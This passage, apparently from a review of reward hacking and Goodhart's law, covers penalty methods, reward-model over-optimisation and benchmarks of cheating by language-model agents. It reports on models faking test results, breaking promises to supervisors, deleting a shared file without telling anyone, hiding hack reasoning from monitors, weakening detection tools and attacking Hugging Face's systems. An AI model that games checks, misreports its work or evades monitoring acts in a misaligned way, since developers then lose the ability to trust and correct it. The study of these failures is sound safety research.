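Karwowski and colleagues give a general explanation of Goodhart's law using geometry. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, both rewards rise at first. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn also slows the proxy's rise, so later progress depends more on differences between the proxy and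 the true reward.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This figure depends on the choice of environments and proxies, and it includes very small falls, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in real projects.

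The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F_{\pi_{i+1}} - F_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin\theta\;\lVert \tilde R\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in visit counts. The term $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ on the right is the length of the proxy's direction, which equals the fastest possible gain. For the robot, the gain is 2.16 at first and 0.71 once it has no idle time left. Because 0.71 is below the threshold of 1.34, training stops at the second row of the table, where the true reward is 2.4.

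Stopping there guards against a fall in the true reward whenever that reward is within 38 degrees of the proxy, but it also gives up gains when continuing would have been better. If an hour in the kitchen were worth 3 to the owner and an hour in the attic 1, stopping would give 2.2 per hour instead of 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer must also know how wrong the proxy could be, and the rule may fail if the designer's limit on the angle is too low.

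Generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward also optimises the proxy, even without training, and the true reward can fall if $n$ is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a condition for the value of $n$ at which the true reward stops rising. For example, let $u$ be an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let its true reward be $u - u^{20}$, which rises for most of the range but falls to 0 at the top. The average true reward is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.63 for the best of four or five, and 0.16 for the best of 100.

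### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers often choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In normal driving, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. This stops being true when an agent holds cars on a slip road indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a correlation measured on normal driving includes almost no such cases.

A high correlation can therefore hide a serious fault. Suppose that under the starting policy, half of the steps earn 0 and half earn 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. The exception is one step in 10,000, which enters a loophole where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is −5. The correlation between the two rewards is still 0.98. A policy that stays in the loophole raises the proxy from about 0.5 to 5 per step and lowers the true reward from about 0.5 to −5.

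Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting how far training can change the states and actions that the agent visits. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the shares of time that the old and new policies spend on each state and action, then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

A policy that stays in the loophole has a $\chi^2$ of 9,999. One that earns 1 on 90 per cent of ordinary steps and enters the loophole no more often than before has a $\chi^2$ of 0.64.

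*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) sets out a standard inequality that shows why limiting this quantity helps. The proxy's average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its root-mean-square error under the old policy. In the example, the error is 10 in the loophole and 0 elsewhere, so the root-mean-square error under the old policy is 0.1. The upper bound on the average error is therefore 10 for the first policy and 0.13 for the second.

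Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee about the true reward. Write $r$ for the correlation under the starting policy, $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\tilde J$ for the changes in average true and proxy reward per step, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

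This guarantees an improvement of at least 0.33 per step for the second policy, which actually improves by 0.40, but it guarantees nothing useful for the policy that stays in the loophole. The designer can therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The penalty shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

The correlation $r$ is hard to estimate. If the designer estimated it from 1,000 steps, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of those steps entered the loophole. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero. The guarantee depends on the real correlation, so a careful designer would use a larger penalty than the formula gives for the measured correlation.

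The usual penalty in language model training, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, instead limits changes in the probability of each action. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up to large changes in the states the agent reaches. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the old policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

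Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on the five tasks where training on the proxy alone had produced a worse policy than the starting one. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Task | Starting policy | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
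| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The $\chi^2$ penalty did better in every task, with the largest gains in insulin dosing and tomato watering. For single answers from a language model, penalising visited states is the same as penalising actions, so that row compares only the two divergences. The pandemic result is still far below the −2.65 that training on the true reward achieved, because staying close to a mediocre policy limits how much the new one can improve. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strengths, which designers can't do if they can't measure it.

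### When a KL penalty fails

For a language model, the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. Suppose a worthless answer gets a proxy reward of $t$, and the new policy gives it once in $t$ attempts. This adds about 1 to the average proxy reward, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence depends on how rare the answer was before training, and with a heavy tail the divergence can approach zero as $t$ grows.

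| Proxy reward of the answer ($t$) | New policy's chance of giving it | KL if the old chance was $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL if the old chance was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the model's proxy reward can rise without limit while its KL divergence stays close to 0. Almost all its answers stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. With a light tail, the same increase in proxy reward always requires about 1 unit of KL divergence.

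In the heavy-tailed column, $\chi^2$ stays close to 1, so a $\chi^2$ penalty would still discourage this policy. But if the old chance were $1/t^{1.5}$, $\chi^2$ would shrink towards 0 as well. This doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the rewards to have a finite standard deviation under the starting policy.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true reward as high as the designer likes if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say real reward models seem to violate it. For example, a reward model that favours long answers makes larger errors on rambling ones.

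They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests the failure was not a practical danger for these models, but it doesn't rule out heavy tails in others. The theorem proves only that bad policies with high proxy rewards exist, so training might still find a better one.

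*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes of selecting ever more strongly for a proxy. In the benign case, the true reward has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, and further selection keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier, further selection first becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that if the error depends on the true reward, the outcome depends on that relationship as well as on the tails. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true reward is low, so strong selection on the proxy drives the true reward towards 0. This happens faster with a lighter tail, because an error of a given large size then occurs at an even lower true reward. A designer therefore needs to know which outputs receive too high a proxy reward, as well as how large the errors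 can be.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compared penalties in controlled tests. With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed proxy, the reward used for evaluation rose at first and then fell as the proxy continued to rise. With higher-order Rényi penalties, which are larger when training makes very rare outputs common, the two rewards moved together more closely.

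Limiting the size of the reward is a simpler way to remove heavy tails. For example, a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't give any answer an extremely large reward. But a limited reward can still measure the wrong thing. In the budget example, the proxy never exceeds 10, and pursuing it still lowers the true reward.

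## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed reward

A strong agent may find exploits that a weak one misses. To test this, Pan and colleagues trained agents of different ability on the same flawed reward, for each of several flawed rewards, and scored their behaviour with the true reward.

### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

The first environment is a traffic simulator, in which the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, the agent manages an epidemic in a population that resembles that of Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. In the third, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and scores points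 by destroying enemies.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks. They measured an agent's ability mainly by the number of parameters in its neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
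| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
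| Insulin | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Beyond a certain network size, the agent switches to a different strategy, which raises the proxy reward sharply and lowers the true reward.

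A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so they also varied three other things, each in one environment.

| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Amount of testing for infection | Epidemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

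The training-time result complicates the count of five because it comes from a proxy that the first table lists as harmless, the Riverraid one that penalises jerky movement too little. Using a larger network with that proxy did no damage, but training for longer did.

The other two results are weaker evidence about optimisation. If finer control of the car doesn't raise the proxy reward, the agent hasn't become better at pursuing the proxy. It may have learned a different policy that scores about the same.

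### What the stronger agents did

On the merging road, the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their cars on the slip road, so the far more numerous cars already on the highway didn't have to brake. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time. The network that Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable behaviour on this task had one hidden layer of four units, so even a "larger" network could be small by modern standards.

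In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy was better for health and the economy, but the true reward also included political cost, and restrictions may cause unrest when infections aren't visible.

The insulin agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost to a low-income patient, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

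A more capable agent can also do better on both the proxy and the true reward, as happened in the game Riverraid. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. The stationary plane earned a high proxy reward because it survived without shooting.

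### Looking for warning signs

A designer who can't measure the true reward during training might check beforehand that the proxy correlates with it. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 attempts by each of two policies, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive even where reward hacking occurred, though it was lower for the second policy. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed.

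The correlation is still somewhat informative, because the most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. But a phase transition switches the agent to a different policy, and a correlation measured under one policy is a poor guide to another, as in the loophole example.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies directly, by comparing them with one trusted policy that people had checked. At regular intervals, their detector measured the difference between the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. It then calculated either the average difference over the attempt or the range between the largest and smallest. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger measures in the table are two ways of calculating the difference.

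Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
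| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The detectors that used averages did badly on the epidemic task, perhaps because an early lockdown differs from the trusted policy on only a few days, and averaging dilutes that difference. To choose the best detector for each task, a designer would have to test them on policies already known to be bad.

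The figures are also rough. The first task had seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, making 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost five points. The detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so a much better policy could look just as suspicious as a harmful one.

### How far the result reaches

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be wrong, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. They also chose the true rewards, and someone who valued the diabetic patient's safety above the cost of insulin would count that case as a success for the proxy.

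The experiments show that a reward can pass a test with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. A steady trend can also be misleading, since the results from the smaller networks gave little warning of the four sudden changes. The four cases without a fall show that more capability does not always make a flawed reward worse.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Many designers train a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing the proxy by hand. Such a model has unintended faults. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its score from the reward model after the quality of its outputs has started to fall. Stiennon and colleagues found this in 2020, when a model they had trained too hard on a learned reward wrote summaries that people liked less.

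Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a large reward model as the "true" reward and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward, the gain in true reward followed

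$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, with $\beta \log d$ in place of $\beta d$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The divergence from choosing the best of $n$ answers is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives the following.

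| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the whole table. Larger proxy models gave a higher peak in true reward. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point, but didn't increase the true reward at a given distance. The "true" reward was itself a model, so the exact curve may not hold for human judgement.

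One cause of the fall is that training leads the policy towards the outputs the reward model scores highest, and reward models are less reliable on these outputs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bai and colleagues found this lower reliability in 2022 in a model that predicted human preferences.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more recent case. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned such creatures more often. The fault was harmless, but it carried over to later models because OpenAI trained them on some of the earlier models' outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning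 goblins.

Wang and colleagues describe length, politeness and confident formatting as features that can grow in the same way. Each tends to accompany good answers in the judgements used to train the reward model, and a policy can increase each more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

### Rewards that fail with a new agent

A learned reward can look sound because the agent that learned alongside it behaves well. Usually, the agent attempts the task, people compare pairs of clips of its attempts, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. If the agent starts to exploit an error in the reward, the next comparisons can correct it. McKinney and colleagues removed this safeguard by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch.

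They first used HalfCheetah, a simulation in which an agent learns to run on two legs. A program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons, so they could measure exactly how well each agent did. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

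Longer training improved the original agents but made the new ones worse, probably because a well-trained agent produces mostly good attempts, so the comparisons rarely include bad or middling ones. The reward model then learns to tell good running from very good running, but not how to guide an agent that can't yet run. In this case, the reward probably failed both as a definition of the task and as guidance for learning it.

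A second experiment shows that the definition can also fail. The original agents earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms connected by a doorway. They mostly stayed there, so the reward models had little data about the other room, and some accidentally gave parts of it very high scores. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes did better than the original agents, but almost as often did much worse, with a true return close to 0.

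When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the correct room scores 3 per step, and one of the five models gives an unfamiliar square 10 while the others give it 0. An agent trained on the faulty model alone would go to that square, but the average score there is only 2, so an agent trained on the average would prefer the correct room.

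Both tasks are simple, and training the original agent for longer had no clear effect in the small gridworlds. The experiments still show a gap in the usual evaluation. If an agent behaves well, reward learning worked for that agent, but another agent may reach situations that the first never visited.

### Language models that pass the test

Developers who train language models to program often use a verifier that runs a set of tests. A model can pass them by writing a working program, or by taking a shortcut such as storing the expected answers or changing the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) made both of these shortcuts easy in a collection of programming problems, and found explicit reward hacking by the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

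Models can also look up a solution instead of working it out. Jain (2026), of the software company Cursor, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. Rogero reports that 63 per cent of the successful attempts in this review had retrieved a known solution. According to the US standards institute NIST, Scale AI found that models' scores fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

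Training can reinforce test hacking because the verifier gives a hack and an honest solution the same reward. If a model solves a hard problem honestly in 5 per cent of attempts and hacks the tests in 10 per cent, the hacks receive, on average, twice as much reinforcement in total as the honest solutions. More training will raise the pass rate whichever behaviour spreads, so the developer can't tell from the pass rate which one is spreading.

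Telling a model not to cheat has had limited effect. Rogero reproduces 2025 results for one task from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original instructions, the model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 per cent when the model was asked to use only the methods the designer intended. None of the wordings brought the rate below 70 per cent.

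In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test. According to Rogero, the models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems during training for more than two months. OpenAI closed the gaps it found and continued training, but within days the models found another way in. A developer who reinforces successful attempts without knowing how they succeeded may also reinforce a general habit of looking for weaknesses.

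Studies disagree on whether more capable language models hack more often. Rogero found mixed results. Jain found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the same pattern, except in Claude models, while *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the lowest hacking rate was 0 per cent. But models that didn't hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions.

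These results don't contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who changed the agent while holding the reward fixed. When a company releases a more capable model, it has usually also changed its tests, training data and safety training, so a comparison of released models measures the combined effect of all these changes.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also becomes less trustworthy in general. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks they knew to be hackable, taken from Anthropic's own training.

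As the model learned to hack its rewards, other kinds of misbehaviour also increased, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training did not reward any of these. In 12 per cent of attempts at one test, the model tried to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks.

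The study also tested why the behaviour spreads. When the training instructions told the model that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but its other misbehaviour increased much less. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the spread. Plausibly, a model that hacks against its instructions learns to disregard what people want, while one with permission to hack learns only to follow odd instructions. Rogero notes that researchers still understand this effect poorly and have found gaps in it.

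The researchers chose hackable tasks and supplied knowledge of how to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the problem arises in normal training. It does show that the damage from a flawed reward can spread beyond the task the reward was designed for.

### Siding with the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which the model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on it. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model seeks reward without hacking it when it considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would notice, and does the work properly instead.

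A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a well-intentioned one by its behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

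The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They set the grader against another authority because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. Following the grader could then just be an attempt to help the user.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the work only by using that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

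| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the company's leaders wanted honesty as it had before reading any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it honest most of the time. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

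To check that this wasn't limited to honesty, Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with three harmless choices of programming style, at four stages of training and on 14 tasks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, company leaders or the law. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader. The trend was strong in two of the four main tasks and mixed in the others.

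The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to hack. For one style choice, an open OpenAI model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after this training. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Hacking and reward-seeking therefore seem related, but how strongly varies a lot between models.

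The o3 results come from one training run, and released models also receive safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiers, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little relevant training, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's tasks. One failed replication on a different model can't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to assume all such training produces reward-seekers.

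### Which habits training favours

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, over a collection of separate tricks.

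A habit of working out what the grader rewards gains a larger advantage over tricks that work in only one environment as training environments become more varied. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments that each have their own loophole. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000. The habit can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case. The intended behaviour can too, so whether training favours it over the habit depends on how often the grader's judgement differs from the developer's wishes.

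More varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, because a new environment can make the wrong goal earn less reward. But variety alone does not correct a model that accurately predicts the grader's scores, because that model earns a high reward in every new environment.

### How often current models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least once and that most did not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

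The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and repeats each version of a scenario five times. The table combines its published figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
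|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad enough to include harmful shortcuts that don't require exploiting a scoring rule. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore can't be compared directly with those for models that fake test results.

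How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Both conditions used the same models, with no training in between.

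Low rates are particularly hard to measure. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network that caught 83 per cent of hacks while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest runs. If only 1 per cent of runs contain a hack, it would flag about six honest runs for every hack it catches. The network also relied on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, its AUROC fell from 95 to 62 per cent, close to the worst results of Pan and colleagues' detectors. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids much of this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks and using a program that can reliably tell when an agent has used one. This method can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

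### Better training or better at pleasing graders

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in Gray Swan's test. One explanation is that the developers have closed loopholes in their training tasks and taught the models not to cheat. The differences between companies support this, because if capability determined the cheating rate, the strongest models should have similar rates whoever made them, and they should not cheat least. The UK institute also concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its safety training, and not on capability alone. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the developers can't have trained on them directly.

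The other explanation is that the models have become better at recognising when someone is checking. Private test items don't rule this out, because a model can recognise the kind of situation without having seen the exact task. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and chose the answer that would look right. Training can also produce such a result. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising models for reasoning openly about hacks could teach them to hide the reasoning and keep hacking.

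Both explanations can be true, and the difference may not matter much for a user whose work is always checked. It matters when nobody checks the model's work or the checker can be fooled. If a model avoids cheating because it predicts it will be caught, that reason doesn't apply in these cases.

Better training is a better-supported explanation than reward-seeking for the differences between companies, but the evidence doesn't establish why a model with a low cheating rate behaves well. The evidence for reward-seeking shows that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes mainly from versions of o3 without safety training. Another low cheating rate would fit both explanations, so a better test would be to change what the newest released models believe about their graders and see whether they start to cheat.

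## How reward functions are designed, checked and repaired

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward until they are satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report that 92 per cent of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way. Trial and error exposes obvious faults, such as a reward that leads an agent to drive in circles. But designers usually test the reward with only one algorithm and a few settings, so it may suit only those.

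### Rewards that fit one learner

Booth and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and must then return to the water to drink.

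The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The faithful version gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. They then changed a setting and ranked the versions again. They also compared algorithms, using 107 rewards written by people. A2C in the table is a policy gradient method, and DDQN is a variant of DQN.

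| Comparison | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A reward's rank with one learner barely predicted its rank with another. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99.

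Changing the discount factor can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. The comparisons of learning rates and algorithms don't have this complication, and their correlations are nearly as low. Random variation between runs probably lowered all the correlations somewhat, since each score was an average of only ten runs.

If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then uses that reward to compare algorithms, the comparison favours the team's own. Quick learning is also limited evidence about the quality of a reward, because the speed may depend on the algorithm. Among the 107 rewards, the faithful one was the best for both PPO and A2C, so people's attempts to improve on it gained nothing with those two algorithms.

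### What experts write

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. More than half of them were doctoral students. Every available algorithm could learn from the faithful reward, but 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

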